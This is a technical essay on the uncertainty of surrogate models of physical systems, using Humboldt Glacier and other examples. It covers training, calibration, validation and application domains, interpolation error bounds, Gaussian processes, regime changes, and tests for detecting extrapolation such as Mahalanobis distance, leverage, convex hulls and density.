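# Interpolation and extrapolation uncertainty in learned models of physical systems

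## Training, validation and application domains

A surrogate is a function that approximates a slower reference model of a physical system. The reference model is usually a simulation that solves the system's governing equations numerically, and sometimes a laboratory experiment. Engineers run the reference model under a limited number of conditions, fit the surrogate to the results, and then evaluate the surrogate instead. In *Surrogates for Physics-based and Data-driven Modelling of Parametric Systems*, Giacomini and Díez (2026) write this as x(μ) ≈ S(μ), where μ is a list of inputs such as flow speed or material stiffness, x(μ) is the output of the reference model, and S is the surrogate, which may be a polynomial, a statistical interpolation or a neural network. A surrogate is worth building when engineers need the output many times, for instance to optimise a design or to work out how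 uncertainty in the inputs affects the output.

Humboldt Glacier in northern Greenland is a useful example because it has a surrogate, a reference model and field measurements. A simulation of the glacier must solve for the ice velocity at every time step, which takes most of the computing time. In *A Hybrid Deep Neural Operator/Finite Element Method for Ice-Sheet Modeling*, He, Perego and colleagues (2023) replaced this solve with a neural operator, a network that maps whole input fields (the ice thickness and the friction at the glacier's bed) to a whole output field (the velocity). They kept the conventional finite-element method, which divides the ice into small cells, to compute the change in thickness. Nobody can measure the friction under the ice directly, so a sea-level projection needs many runs with different plausible friction fields, and He and colleagues made 2,000. A run took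 123 seconds on average with the finite-element model and 24 with the hybrid, so 2,000 runs take nearly three days with the finite-element model and about thirteen hours with the hybrid. The thirteen hours don't include the 280 finite-element runs used for the training data.

### Two gaps

Two gaps separate a surrogate from the world. For a given condition, let S be the surrogate's prediction, R the output of the reference model and y what the real system does. Then

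S − y = (S − R) + (R − y).

Training and testing a surrogate only on simulations addresses only S − R. For Humboldt, this difference is small. Over the 100 simulated years that supplied the training data, the hybrid model's ice thickness differed from the finite-element result by at most 3%.

The gap R − y can be far larger. He and colleagues' reference model makes friction at the bed proportional to the ice's sliding speed. In *The contribution of Humboldt Glacier, northern Greenland, to sea-level rise through 2100* (2022), Hillebrand, Hoffman and colleagues compared that linear law with laws they had tuned to the glacier's observed speedup, in which friction rises much more slowly with speed. The tuned laws gave up to twice as much sea-level rise by 2100. A perfect surrogate of the linear-law model would reproduce that shortfall. The gap is common enough that *RealPDEBench* (2026), a benchmark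 for learned models of physical systems, pairs simulations with real-world measurements.

The size of an error also depends on the quantity of interest, which is the output used to make a decision, such as the peak temperature in a turbine blade. For Humboldt, it is the change in the mass of ice above flotation, because ice that already floats does not raise sea level when it melts. The hybrid and the finite-element model differed by at most about 10% in this quantity over the first 100 years, compared with 3% in thickness. The difference is probably larger for the mass change because it is a small difference between two large masses, so a modest relative error in thickness becomes a larger relative error in the change.

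### The four domains

A condition is a point in a space whose axes are the chosen inputs, such as speed, temperature, geometry and time. Four regions of that space matter.

The training domain is the set of conditions covered by the data used to fit the surrogate. For the Humboldt network, it consists of 280 friction fields drawn from one probability distribution, with 100 years of ice evolution for each, all under one climate scenario.

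The calibration domain is the set of conditions at which modellers adjust a model's physical parameters until its output matches measurements. Calibration and training both fit numbers to data, but training sets a network's weights, which have no physical meaning, while calibration sets parameters such as a friction coefficient, which the modeller believes to describe something in the world. Some surrogates have no calibration domain. *Enabling Real-Time Training of a Wildfire-to-Smoke Map with Multilinear Operators* (2026) documents the verification, validation and application domains of a wildfire-smoke surrogate and marks calibration as not applicable, because there were no unknown parameters to infer.

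The validation domain is the set of conditions at which someone has compared predictions with independent data. Roy and Oberkampf (2012), in *Validation*, take it to be the set of points where experiments took place, whereas the *validation domain* entry from NAFEMS, the engineering-simulation association, includes the whole region those points span, on the assumption that error at an interior point resembles the error at its tested neighbours. In machine learning, a "validation set" is usually a held-back part of the dataset that also supplies the training data, and developers use it to choose between versions of a model. In engineering, validation means comparing predictions with measurements of the real system, so a surrogate can pass the machine-learning check without anyone having attempted the engineering one.

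The application domain is the set of conditions under which people will use the model. Roy and Oberkampf point out that it generally differs from the validation domain, so modelers must extend an error estimate from the validation domain to the application domain.

Jakeman, Barba and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning*, illustrate the scheme with Humboldt Glacier. The modeller calibrates the model on the ice's present velocity, validates it on a decade of change in the grounding line (where the ice leaves its bed and begins to float), and uses it to predict the glacier's mass in 2100. Both the time and the quantity change at each step.

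Why a good fit to the calibration data is not enough becomes clear from what Hillebrand and colleagues actually did. Their friction law is

τ = N μ u^q,

where τ is the friction stress at the bed, N the effective pressure there, u the sliding speed, μ a friction parameter that varies from place to place, and q an exponent between 0 and 1. They first found the μ that best reproduced the velocities of 2007, with q set to 1/3. For any other q they could then replace μ by μ u^(1/3 − q), using the 2007 speeds. The substitution leaves the friction of 2007 exactly as it was, so every value of q fits the 2007 velocities almost equally well.

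Different values of the exponent q give different friction once the ice speeds up. If the sliding speed doubles, friction doubles under the linear law (q = 1) but rises by only about 10% with q = 1/7. Because a single snapshot cannot be used to choose between these values, Hillebrand and colleagues ran the model forward from 2007 to 2018 with the glacier's observed retreat imposed on it. They found that exponents between 1/7 and 1/5 came closest to reproducing the speedup in the fast-flowing ice. They then used the same period to tune the rate at which icebergs break off.

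Hillebrand and colleagues used for calibration the decade that Jakeman and colleagues' scheme uses for validation. This was reasonable, since the 2007 velocities alone would not have determined the exponent. But data used to set a parameter can no longer check it independently. Roy and Oberkampf point out that calibration produces a modified model, whose accuracy must still be assessed against new data. Hillebrand and colleagues got the same range when they repeated the tuning with velocities from 2015–2016, but those years lie inside the same decade.

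Their projection for 2100 is 5.2 to 8.7 mm of sea-level rise, and the simulations behind it include conditions that did not occur during the decade. In many of the runs, a sizable floating ice shelf grows by the middle of the century. Iceberg calving can also become much faster than anything on record, so the modellers had to cap it at 3 km a year. Without a cap, the simulated glacier reached sustained speeds of 35 to 40 km a year, which they judged unreasonable. The observations from 2007 to 2018 are of little use in choosing the cap.

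### Why training and validation domains differ

Training data for a surrogate often come from simulation, so the extent of the training domain depends on how much computing is available. Validation against the real system is limited to the times and places where measurements have been taken. The Humboldt network learned from a century of simulated ice beginning in 2007, while the measurements in Hillebrand and colleagues' study cover about a decade. When the network predicts the ice in 2090, it is therefore interpolating in time within its training data, but the physics is being extrapolated some seventy years past the last measurement. Checking only whether an input lies inside the training domain would not detect this extrapolation.

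The checked region can also extend beyond the training domain. He and colleagues continued both their surrogate and their reference model to year 150, fifty years past the end of the training data. The difference in thickness between the two kept growing, mostly linearly. This comparison covers only the difference between the surrogate and the reference model.

### Model-form error and the two kinds of uncertainty

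Model-form error comes from the structure of a model and remains even with the best parameter values. The National Research Council's *Model Validation and Prediction* (2012) has a simple example, in which the task is to predict how long a softball takes to fall 100 m. The available measurements are drops of a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball from heights of up to 60 m. A model with gravity alone, its one parameter g fitted to the bowling ball, predicts the bowling ball well and the other two badly. The fault is the missing air resistance, and no value of g will supply it. The usual way to write this is

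measurement = η(x, θ) + δ(x) + ε,

where η is the model's output at condition x with parameters θ, δ is the discrepancy between model and reality, and ε is noise.

Adding a drag term to the model corrects the misfit for the three balls. Predicting the fall of a softball from 100 m still requires extrapolating in height, and no softball has been tested. The softball's radius and density lie within the range of the tested balls, but its surface smoothness may not, and smoothness is not one of the model's inputs. A domain defined only by the model's inputs can omit a variable that affects the prediction.

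Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, which more data or better theory could reduce. Uncertainty about the friction under Humboldt Glacier is epistemic, because the bed has a definite friction that nobody knows well. Aleatory uncertainty comes from variation in the system itself, which more data cannot remove. The National Academies' *Glossary of Terms Related to Verification, Validation, and Uncertainty Quantification* gives radioactive decay as an example. A longer record improves the estimate of the decay rate but does not show when the next atom will decay. The glossary also counts the toss of a die as aleatory, although enough information would in principle make it predictable. In practice, then, the boundary between the two kinds of uncertainty depends on what the modeller has decided not to track.

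An uncertainty estimated by random sampling can still be epistemic. He and colleagues drew their 2,000 friction fields from a probability distribution, but Humboldt has only one bed. The spread in their mass-loss results mostly reflects ignorance about that bed and would narrow with better knowledge of it. Roy and Oberkampf would describe a purely epistemic quantity by an interval with no probabilities inside it, whereas the National Research Council's examples mostly use Bayesian methods, which assign probabilities to unknown constants. Roy and Oberkampf also class model-form uncertainty as epistemic, since further experiments or a better model would reduce it, though more runs of the same model would not.

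### What an average test error covers

Developers usually report a surrogate's accuracy as an average over a test set, for instance the mean squared error

(1/n) Σ |S(x_i) − R(x_i)|²,

where x_1 to x_n are the test conditions. A condition absent from the test set contributes no term to this sum. One could replace the surrogate's output there with any number whatever and the average would not move. What links the average to an untested condition is an assumption that the condition resembles the tested ones, and the average cannot supply it.

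He and colleagues tested their best Humboldt network on a narrow range of conditions. Its relative squared error was about 0.2% on friction fields it had not trained on, but those fields came from the same distribution as the training fields, with the same typical distance (50 km) over which friction varies, and the runs used the same climate scenario. On a simpler, synthetic ice sheet, they varied that distance and trained a separate network for each value. The test error was seven to eleven times larger at 20 km than at 80 km, even though each network was trained on fields with the same typical distance as its test fields. The 0.2% is therefore not a reliable estimate of the error on a bed where friction varies over shorter distances, or in a warmer climate that thins the ice into shapes absent from the training runs.

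Average error can also mislead within the test set, because it covers every point of the output field, while the quantity of interest may depend on only a few. *Benchmarking neural surrogates on realistic spatiotemporal multiphysics flows* (2025) tested more than a dozen families of surrogate on reacting flows and found that models with high correlation scores still missed key transient structures and integral quantities. In *Do Better Scores Mean Better Physics?*, Chakraborty and Chen (2026) deliberately damped the output of neural operators for simulated and measured flow around an airfoil. The benchmark error and the total energy of the velocity fluctuations gave conflicting assessments of the result. This was a single benchmark, but the mechanism is ordinary, since a prediction that smooths away fluctuations can have a low average error and still get their energy wrong.

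### Why data run out towards the application

Often a model cannot be tested under the conditions in which it will be used. Jakeman and colleagues describe how, from verification to application, the system becomes more complex and the data become scarcer. Verification checks whether a code solves its equations correctly, and anyone with the equations can invent test problems for it. Calibration and validation need measurements, which the National Research Council notes are easier to get from experiments that isolate a single effect, such as the strength of a material, than from experiments that combine many, which are expensive and rare. The quantity of interest itself may be difficult or impossible to observe. The state of a glacier in 2100 cannot be measured yet, and steel in a reactor that an operator wants to run past its planned life takes decades to accumulate the relevant exposure.

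Forecasts of ordinary weather can be checked against the actual weather the next day. In a year of such comparisons for Norman, Oklahoma, 90% of actual daily highs were within 6°F of the US National Weather Service's forecast. With that many comparisons, a modeller can estimate the error directly from the record without understanding its source. Most users of surrogates have only a few validation points and an application some distance from them, and what they can conclude depends on where the application lies. Between the validated conditions, data on all sides limit how much the error can plausibly vary, and additional checks narrow that range. Beyond those conditions, there is data on one side at most, the error may grow with distance, and any estimate of its size depends on assumptions about the system that cannot be tested with the existing data.

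## Error between the points that were checked

Between two checked conditions, the error depends on how far apart they are, how sharply the output bends between them, and how noisy the data are. A simple surrogate shows how these combine. It has one input x, data at points a distance h apart, and straight lines joining neighbouring points.

### The bound for straight lines

Let a and b = a + h be neighbouring data points, f the true function and L the line through f(a) and f(b). Pick any x between a and b and define

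g(t) = f(t) − L(t) − K(t − a)(t − b),

choosing the constant K so that g(x) = 0. Now g is zero at a, x and b. A smooth function has a point of zero slope between any two of its zeros, so g′ is zero at two points or more, and by the same argument g″ is zero at some point ξ between those. The second derivative of a line is 0 and that of (t − a)(t − b) is 2, so f″(ξ) = 2K. Putting this into g(x) = 0 gives

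f(x) − L(x) = ½ f″(ξ)(x − a)(x − b).

The product (x − a)(x − b) is largest in size at the midpoint, where it equals h²/4. If the size of f″ never exceeds M, then

|f(x) − L(x)| ≤ h²M/8.

For sin x, M = 1. A spacing of 0.5 gives a bound of 0.031 and a spacing of 0.25 gives 0.008, so halving the spacing cuts the bound to a quarter. The bound is close to the real error at the peak, where the line between data points 0.25 to either side passes 0.031 below the curve.

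The weakness is that the data do not supply M. Adding a ripple of 0.2 sin(4πx) to sin x would not change data taken at multiples of 0.25, where the ripple is zero, but it would change the function by 0.2 halfway between those points. To rule out such a ripple, an engineer has to know something about the system, for instance that a beam's deflection varies gradually with load. Likewise, the NAFEMS convention of counting the space between experiments as validated is safe only if the discrepancy between model and reality curves little from one experiment to the next.

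Noise in the data adds a second term to the error bound. The line's height at x is a weighted average of two data values, so if each value is wrong by up to ε, the total error is at most h²M/8 + ε. With ε = 0.01, refining the sine data from a spacing of 0.25 to 0.125 lowers the bound from 0.018 to 0.012, and no further refinement brings it below 0.01. Simulated data have errors too. Saberi, França and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Modes and Data-Efficient Remedies for Transformer-Based Prediction of Viscoplastic Flows*, study pastes and similar fluids, which flow only where the stress exceeds a threshold and elsewhere move as a solid plug. They note that the computed speed and width of the plug can depend on the grid resolution and the solver's tolerances.

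Independent random noise is easier to deal with than a solver error that pushes every sample the same way, because a fit through many points averages out the noise but not the solver error. In Demanet and Townsend's *Stable Extrapolation of Analytic Functions* (2016), provided the degree of a least-squares polynomial fit stays low, the part of its error caused by noise falls in proportion to 1/√N for N samples, so four times as many samples halve it.

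### Fill distance and the cost of many inputs

With several inputs there is no single spacing, and the usual replacement is the fill distance, the distance from the worst-placed condition in the domain to its nearest data point:

F = max over x of (min over i of ‖x − x_i‖).

The fill distance is also the radius of the largest empty ball that fits among the data. For points 0.1 apart on a line, it is 0.05. *Design of Experiments for Emulations* (2025) restates a theorem by Holger Wendland that, for interpolation with kernels (functions that weight each data point by its distance), the worst-case error goes to zero as the fill distance does. The bound also depends on a measure of the size and roughness of f, so it has the same weakness as M. In the four test cases of *On Prediction Properties of Kriging* (2017), the logarithm of the measured error was close to a linear function of the logarithm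 of the fill distance, as predicted.

The number of points needed to cover a space at a fixed spacing grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Covering the range from 0 to 1 at a spacing of 0.1 takes 11 points for one input and 11¹⁰, or about 2.6 × 10¹⁰, for ten. One finite-element run of Humboldt Glacier took 123 seconds, so that many runs, one at a time, would take about 100,000 years. The ten-dimensional grid would still leave larger gaps than the one-dimensional grid, because the centre of a cell is 0.16 from the nearest data point in ten dimensions and only 0.05 in one.

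More generally, the fill distance of n evenly scattered points in N dimensions shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/N). *Escaping the native space of Sobolev kernels by interpolation* (2025) uses this estimate to derive convergence rates. If the error is proportional to the square of the fill distance, as it is for straight-line interpolation, halving the error takes 1.4 times as many points with one input and 32 times as many with ten.

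Real problems are often easier than this. Some inputs barely affect the output and need few points, and for smoother functions a suitable method's error falls with a higher power of the fill distance. Giacomini and Díez describe sparse grids, which keep only selected points of the full grid. But an input field that varies over short distances takes many numbers to describe, which is probably part of why the ice-sheet networks did worse when friction varied over 20 km than over 80 km.

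### Runge's phenomenon

Exactly one polynomial of degree n − 1 or less passes through n data points, and for some functions it is a very poor surrogate, worse than straight lines joining the same points. Carl Runge's example from 1901 is f(x) = 1/(1 + 25x²) on the interval from −1 to 1, a single bump whose values lie between 0.04 and 1. The polynomial through 11 equally spaced points is wrong by up to 1.9, near the ends of the interval. With 21 points the largest error is about 60. The error is zero at the data points in both cases, so a check there would not detect these errors.

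The error formula for straight lines has a general form that explains the oscillation:

f(x) − p(x) = f⁽ⁿ⁾(ξ)/n! · (x − x₁)(x − x₂)…(x − xₙ).

For the 11 points, the product on the right is about 67 times larger at x = 0.9 than at x = 0.1, because a point near the end is far from most of the data. The high derivatives of Runge's function also grow so quickly that adding points increases the error.

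Polynomials through equally spaced points also amplify noise. Demanet and Townsend show that the sensitivity of the coefficients to small errors in the data grows exponentially with the number of points. They instead use a least-squares fit of much lower degree, which they prove is stable up to degree ½√N for N + 1 points. For 101 points that means degree 5, though they cite experiments in which higher degrees also worked. Placing more of the data near the ends of the range also helps, as does using splines, which join low-degree polynomials smoothly. Polynomials behave even worse outside the range of the data.

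### Gaussian processes

The bounds above limit the worst case and depend on a constant that nobody has measured. A Gaussian process, a method also known as kriging, produces an estimate of the likely error at each condition in exchange for an explicit assumption about smoothness. Betti, Chatzi and Tiso (2026), in *Efficient regime boundary detection in discontinuous simulation models*, define it as a collection of random variables Y(x), one for each condition x, such that any finite set of them has a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function, often set to zero, and a covariance function K(x, x′) specify it completely. A common covariance function is

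K(x, x′) = s² exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2ℓ²),

where s sets the size of the variation and ℓ is the length scale. Outputs at conditions much closer together than ℓ are almost equal, and outputs much further apart are almost independent.

Conditioning on the data gives a prediction and a variance at every x:

mean(x) = k(x)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ **g**

variance(x) = K(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ **K**⁻¹ k(x).

Here **g** lists the measured outputs, **K** holds the covariances between data points, and k(x) holds those between x and each data point. With noise-free data, the variance is zero at each data point because its two terms cancel. It rises in the gaps, where the covariance with the data is weaker, and returns to s² far from all data.

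How much the standard deviation rises between data points depends on ℓ. Midway between two points 0.5 apart, it is 0.04s if ℓ = 1, 0.17s if ℓ = 0.5 and 0.59s if ℓ = 0.25, so the choice of ℓ can change the error bar more than tenfold.

The variance formula does not contain the measured outputs **g**, so developers can calculate how much a planned batch of simulations will reduce the variance before running any of them, as Betti and colleagues describe. The outputs affect the variance only through s and ℓ, which developers usually estimate from the same data. If the data came from the rippled sine at multiples of 0.25, the estimated length scale would be that of the plain sine, and the error bars would be far too narrow.

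### When the physics changes inside the range

All of this assumes that f is smooth. Many physical systems change behaviour at a threshold, where M may not exist. If the slope of f changes abruptly by an amount c, the error of straight-line interpolation is up to ch/4, so it falls in proportion to h rather than h². *Gaussian process surrogate model to approximate power grid simulators* (2025) reports a prediction that was inaccurate near such a kink and improved with more simulations close to it.

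Interpolation error is worse across a jump, because closer data narrow the interval where the error occurs but barely reduce the error itself. Melting a kilogram of ice at 0°C takes 334 kJ, so the heat content of water jumps by that amount there. A straight line between data at −5°C and +5°C is wrong by about 170 kJ next to the melting point, and so is a line between data at −1°C and +1°C.

Kumar, Kumar and Sengupta (2026), in *Supervised machine learning of compressible flow past a rotating cylinder*, documented how a threshold in the flow affects a surrogate model. They ran 144 simulations of flow past a fast-spinning cylinder, using about 1.4 million core hours. The Reynolds number (the ratio of inertial to viscous effects) ranged from 1000 to 6000 in steps of 50, with finer steps above 5300. Up to about 5650, a single pattern of vortex shedding dominates and the forces change gradually.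 Above that, several patterns compete, and the peak lift and drag fluctuate sharply with small changes in Reynolds number.

Kumar and colleagues then fitted three kinds of curve to 80% of the data and kept the rest for validation. Their accuracy score equals the share of the variance the fit explains, so a score of 0% is no better than always predicting the average.

| Curve | Peak drag | Peak lift | Onset time of the instability |
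|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic polynomial | 57.6% | 98.6% | 98.9% |
| Eight Gaussian bumps of one fixed width | 45.2% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Cubic spline | 81.5% | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The cubic and the fixed-width bumps predicted drag poorly because they could not change quickly near the threshold and slowly elsewhere. The spline could adapt locally, and its score for drag rose to 93.1% when it was trained on 90% of the data, though the smaller validation set makes that score less reliable. The scores for lift are averages, so they could be high even if the errors above 5650 are large, because that region is only 7% of the range.

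A Gaussian process with one length scale has the same difficulty as the fixed-width bumps. A long length scale blurs the jump, and a short one widens the error bars everywhere. In the benchmark with artificial jumps in *Generative Bayesian Computation as a Scalable Alternative to Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026), the standard Gaussian process smoothed over the jump. For a fixed length scale, the predicted variance is the same whether two neighbouring outputs agree or differ enormously, so it does not reveal the jump. An engineer would want a warning near such changes, as in the NASA booster design cited by Adjetey and She (2025) in *Mind the Jumps*, whose lift changes sharply with small changes in re-entry speed or angle.

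One remedy is to find the boundary between regimes first, then fit a separate surrogate on each side. Betti and colleagues train a classifier to separate the regimes and run new simulations along its current estimate of the boundary. On simulators with jumps, this generally located the boundary more accurately than Gaussian-process regression did.

Another approach is to use a model whose equations can represent the transition. Flow in a closed box with a sliding lid starts to oscillate at a Reynolds number of about 8000. *Parametric Spectral Submanifolds across Hopf Bifurcations with Applications to Fluid Dynamics* (2026) interpolates a small set of equations for the flow's dominant motion between Reynolds numbers of 7900 and 8500. The onset was at 8019 in the interpolated equations and 8015 in the full calculation. The error was slightly higher at 8100, the test value furthest from any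 training value, which is consistent with the fill-distance argument.

The reference model can also cross the threshold with no sign of it in the output. The neural operator in *Spectrally Safe Neural Operator Warm-Starts for Large-Scale Newton Solvers* (2026) learned steady flows in the same box at Reynolds numbers from 1000 to 10,000. Above about 8000, a solver can still compute a steady solution, but the real flow does not settle into one. A learned model could interpolate perfectly between such solutions and still predict a flow that never occurs. The harm is small here because the operator only supplies a solver's starting guess and the reported test is at 7500.

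Buckling adds a problem that more closely spaced data cannot solve. A straight beam under growing compression stays straight up to a critical load and then bends left or right with equal probability. Hendriks, Rokoš and colleagues (2025) explain in *Equivariant Flow Matching for Symmetry-Breaking Bifurcation Problems* that a model with one output per input can only learn the average of the two, an unbent beam that no test would produce. They instead train a generative model, which draws random samples from the possible outcomes, and its samples included both the left-hand and right-hand shapes.

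*Bi-FORK* (Zimmel, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to porous materials that can buckle into as many as four different patterns. In one example with four patterns, ordinary sampling put 73% of the results in one pattern and none in another. Adding a step that pushes the samples apart recovered all four patterns in that example, but in only about half of the cases across the test set.

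## Testing whether an input lies outside the validated region

The error bounds for interpolation apply only where data surround the new condition. Every test for this compares the new input with a set of data points, so the result depends on which points the engineer supplies. The Humboldt network's prediction for 2090, for instance, passes a test against the training runs but fails one against the measurements. Most published tests use the training points because there are far more of them, but these tests only show whether an input lies within the training domain. To check the validated region, an engineer has to repeat the test with the validation points.

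### Ranges, Mahalanobis distance and leverage

The simplest test checks whether every input of a new point lies between the smallest and largest values of that input in the data. It catches crude mistakes, such as a temperature entered in the wrong unit, but ignores how the inputs vary together.

Suppose the inputs are wind speed and wave height at an offshore platform, with a correlation of 0.95. If we standardise each input by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, the point (1, 1) is a fairly strong wind with fairly high waves, and (1, −1) is the same wind over a fairly calm sea. Both points pass the range test because neither value is unusual on its own, but the data contain almost no calm seas under strong winds. Statisticians call a prediction at a point like (1, −1) hidden extrapolation.

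The Mahalanobis distance would reveal it. This is the distance of a point from the centre of the data, relative to how widely the data spread in that direction. Its square is

D² = (x − m)ᵀ **C**⁻¹ (x − m),

where m is the mean of the data and **C** their covariance matrix. For two standardised inputs with correlation r, this becomes

D² = (x₁² − 2r x₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − r²).

For two inputs with zero mean, unit variance and a correlation of 0.95, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the mean is 0.1/0.0975, or about 1, at (1, 1) and 3.9/0.0975, or 40, at (1, −1). If the inputs are normally distributed, about 60% of the data have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (1, 1), and about two points in a billion have a larger one than (1, −1).

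Leverage is nearly the same quantity, calculated for a regression. If **X** has one row for each data point and one column for each of the p terms in the regression, the leverage of a new point x₀ is

h = x₀ᵀ (**X**ᵀ**X**)⁻¹ x₀.

For a linear regression with a constant term and n data points, the leverage of an input x₀ is h = 1/n + D²/(n − 1), where D is the Mahalanobis distance from x₀ to the mean of the data. If the regression has the right form, the variance of the fitted value at x₀ is h times the variance of the noise. For example, with 100 data points and two inputs that have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.95, the leverage is 0.02 at (1, 1) and 0.41 at (1, −1).

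Using leverage as a test requires choosing a cutoff. Course notes from Dalhousie University treat a new point as hidden extrapolation if its leverage exceeds the largest in the data. JMP, a statistics package, uses a chosen multiple of either the largest leverage or the average, which is p/n. Chemists also need a cutoff when they predict a compound's toxicity or another property from its structure. They call the region where they trust the model its applicability domain, a term regulators also use, and often set the boundary at three times the average leverage. For the platform, that is 0.09, so (1, 1) is inside and (1, −1) is outside.

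Both measures assume that the data form a single cloud around one centre. If the data form a ring or two separate clusters, the mean has a Mahalanobis distance of zero even though there may be no data near it.

### The convex hull

The convex hull follows the outline of the data more closely than an ellipse does. With one input it is the same as the range, but with several it is usually smaller, so, as SAS (2019) points out, a point can lie within the range of every input and still be an extrapolation. A new point z is in the hull of the data x₁ to x_n if and only if there are weights λ₁ to λ_n such that

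z = Σ λ_i x_i, Σ λ_i = 1, and every λ_i ≥ 0.

Finding such weights is a linear program with nothing to minimise, so the solver only has to report whether any weights satisfy the conditions. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) describes hulls as impractical for large problems with many inputs, but most of the computation goes into constructing the hull itself. Barbiero, Squillero and Tonda (2020), in *Modeling Generalization in Machine Learning*, note that finding the faces of a hull is NP-hard, while checking one point takes only polynomial time.

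If no such weights exist, then some weighted sum of the inputs is larger at z than at any data point. For the platform, one example is x₁ − x₂, which equals 2 at (1, −1) and has a standard deviation of only 0.32 in the data.

Like the Mahalanobis distance, the hull counts the empty middle of a ring of data as inside. Barbiero and colleagues acknowledge that a point just outside the hull and close to several data points may also be easier to predict than one in a sparse part of the interior. They also show that the test becomes useless when there are more input variables than data points. The data then lie in a flat slice of the space with no volume, and a new point almost never falls on it.

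### The argument about high dimensions

Having more data points than inputs also does not ensure that a new point lies in the convex hull of the data. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, argue that with more than about 100 dimensions, new samples almost never fall in the hull of any dataset of realistic size. They cite a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point lies in the hull of N earlier ones tends to 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d and to 0 if N is below it. For d = 100, this threshold is about 10¹³ points. A point is outside the hull if some weighted sum of its inputs is larger than the same sum for every point in the data. With 100 inputs there are so many possible sums that this is almost certain to happen for a dataset of realistic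 size.

Real data gave the same result. Balestriero and colleagues passed about a million training photographs through an image-recognition network that represents each as 512 numbers. Using 10 of those numbers, chosen at random, they found that 90% of the test photographs lay in the convex hull of the training photographs. The share fell to 26% with 20 numbers and 1% with 30.

Even when data vary in only a few ways, surrounding a new point can take many samples if the variation is curved. Balestriero and colleagues sampled points along a single curve that winds through many dimensions, and the number needed to surround a new point still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. For data confined to a flat four-dimensional subspace, that number did not grow. This matters for surrogates that take whole fields as inputs, because a set of flow fields generated by varying three parameters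 may surround a new case in the space of the parameters but not in the space of the grid values.

This happens in physical models such as interatomic potentials, which model the forces between atoms, usually as surrogates for quantum-mechanical calculations. They take as input a long list of numbers describing the neighbours of each atom. In *Exploring the robust extrapolation of high-dimensional machine learning potentials*, Zeni, Anelli and colleagues (2021) used linear programs to check whether three collections of atomic environments (an atom and its neighbours) lay within the convex hull of their training data. One collection came from 54 phases of ice, used to test a potential trained on liquid water. Another came from simulations of a 13-atom gold cluster that kept its shape throughout, so the training and test data were very similar.

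When Zeni and colleagues kept only the two directions of greatest variation, every test environment in all three was inside the hull. With 10 to 20 directions, almost none were. In copper, nickel, germanium and silicon a noticeable share stayed inside, but these were exact copies of training environments. The potentials needed the extra directions to reach their best accuracy, so a hull test on such a model would flag nearly every prediction, including the many accurate ones.

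### Enlarged hulls and learned features

A test can also accept points slightly outside the hull. *An Extended Validity Domain for Constraint Learning* (Zhu and Burer, 2025) describes an enlarged hull, proposed by Maragno and colleagues, that includes every point within a distance ε of the original. The user has to choose ε, because the hull alone doesn't determine how large ε should be.

Zhu and Burer's own test is for optimisation, for instance finding the strongest concrete mix according to a learned model. An optimiser tends to choose inputs where the model's errors are most favourable, and these are often far from the data. Zhu and Burer therefore apply the hull test to the inputs and predicted outputs together. Suppose the output is 5 at both data points, x = 0 and x = 1, and the surrogate predicts 2 at x = 0.5. The input 0.5 is in the hull of the inputs, but the pair (0.5, 2) is not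 in the hull of the pairs, because every weighted average of the two data points has an output of 5. On Zhu and Burer's test problems, this version generally brought the predicted value at the chosen solution closer to the true one than the other tests did. However, if the true output does dip between the data points, the test excludes the dip.

Another reply is that the hull is computed in the wrong coordinates. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, trained networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs, then trained a second network to compress the 128 numbers in the last hidden layer into a few and reconstruct the 128 from those. Four to eight numbers were enough to keep the original accuracy. In that smaller space, the vast majority of the test images lay in the hull of the training images.

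This is compatible with what Balestriero and colleagues found, because a point halfway along a curved arc is off the straight line joining the arc's ends, and is on that line once the arc has been straightened. But Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to training examples predicted accuracy better than being in the hull did. A warning system can also miss an unfamiliar input, because the compressing network has learned only from familiar inputs and may place the unfamiliar one among them. One precaution is to measure what the compression loses. Wong and Yang (2026), in *Bias in Universal Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials and its Effects on Fine-Tuning*, do this with the Q-residual, the part of an input that a small set of principal components cannot reproduce. They used it to quantify extrapolation in simulations of a liquid solvent in which some of the potentials had produced chemical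 reactions that do not occur in reality.

### Distance to the nearest data and density

The distance from an input to the nearest data point measures closeness to the data directly. Its largest value over the domain is called the fill distance. The distance is large in the middle of a ring of data, where the convex hull and the Mahalanobis distance both fail. However, it depends on the units of the inputs, so someone must decide how many kelvin count as much as one megapascal. It also ignores how many data points are nearby, so the area around a single stray point looks as safe as a region with hundreds.

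Density estimates address the problem of a stray point. Zeni and colleagues found the nearest neighbours of each test environment and divided their number by the volume they occupied. They chose how many neighbours to include separately for each environment. The average force error rose as this density fell. The exact relationship varied with the material, the model and the way the atoms were described, so a given density does not correspond to a fixed error.

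Schultz, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models*, tested density as a general method for materials. They standardised the inputs and placed a small bump, or kernel, on each training point. The sum of the bumps is the estimated density, and the dissimilarity of a new point is

d = 1 − density(x) / (highest density at any training point).

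It is 0 in the most heavily sampled region and 1 where no training point is close enough for its bump to reach.

There is no agreed definition of a model's domain to check d against, so the tests of d used several, including one based on chemistry. For a dataset on steel strength, d separated alloys like those in the training set from copper-based and aluminium-based ones with a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.98. Precision is the share of accepted cases that belong to the domain, and recall is the share of the domain's cases that the test accepts. For a dataset on diffusion, the figures were 0.64 and 0.80. Reaching 95% precision on the diffusion data required lowering the threshold until the test accepted only 20% of the materials in the domain.

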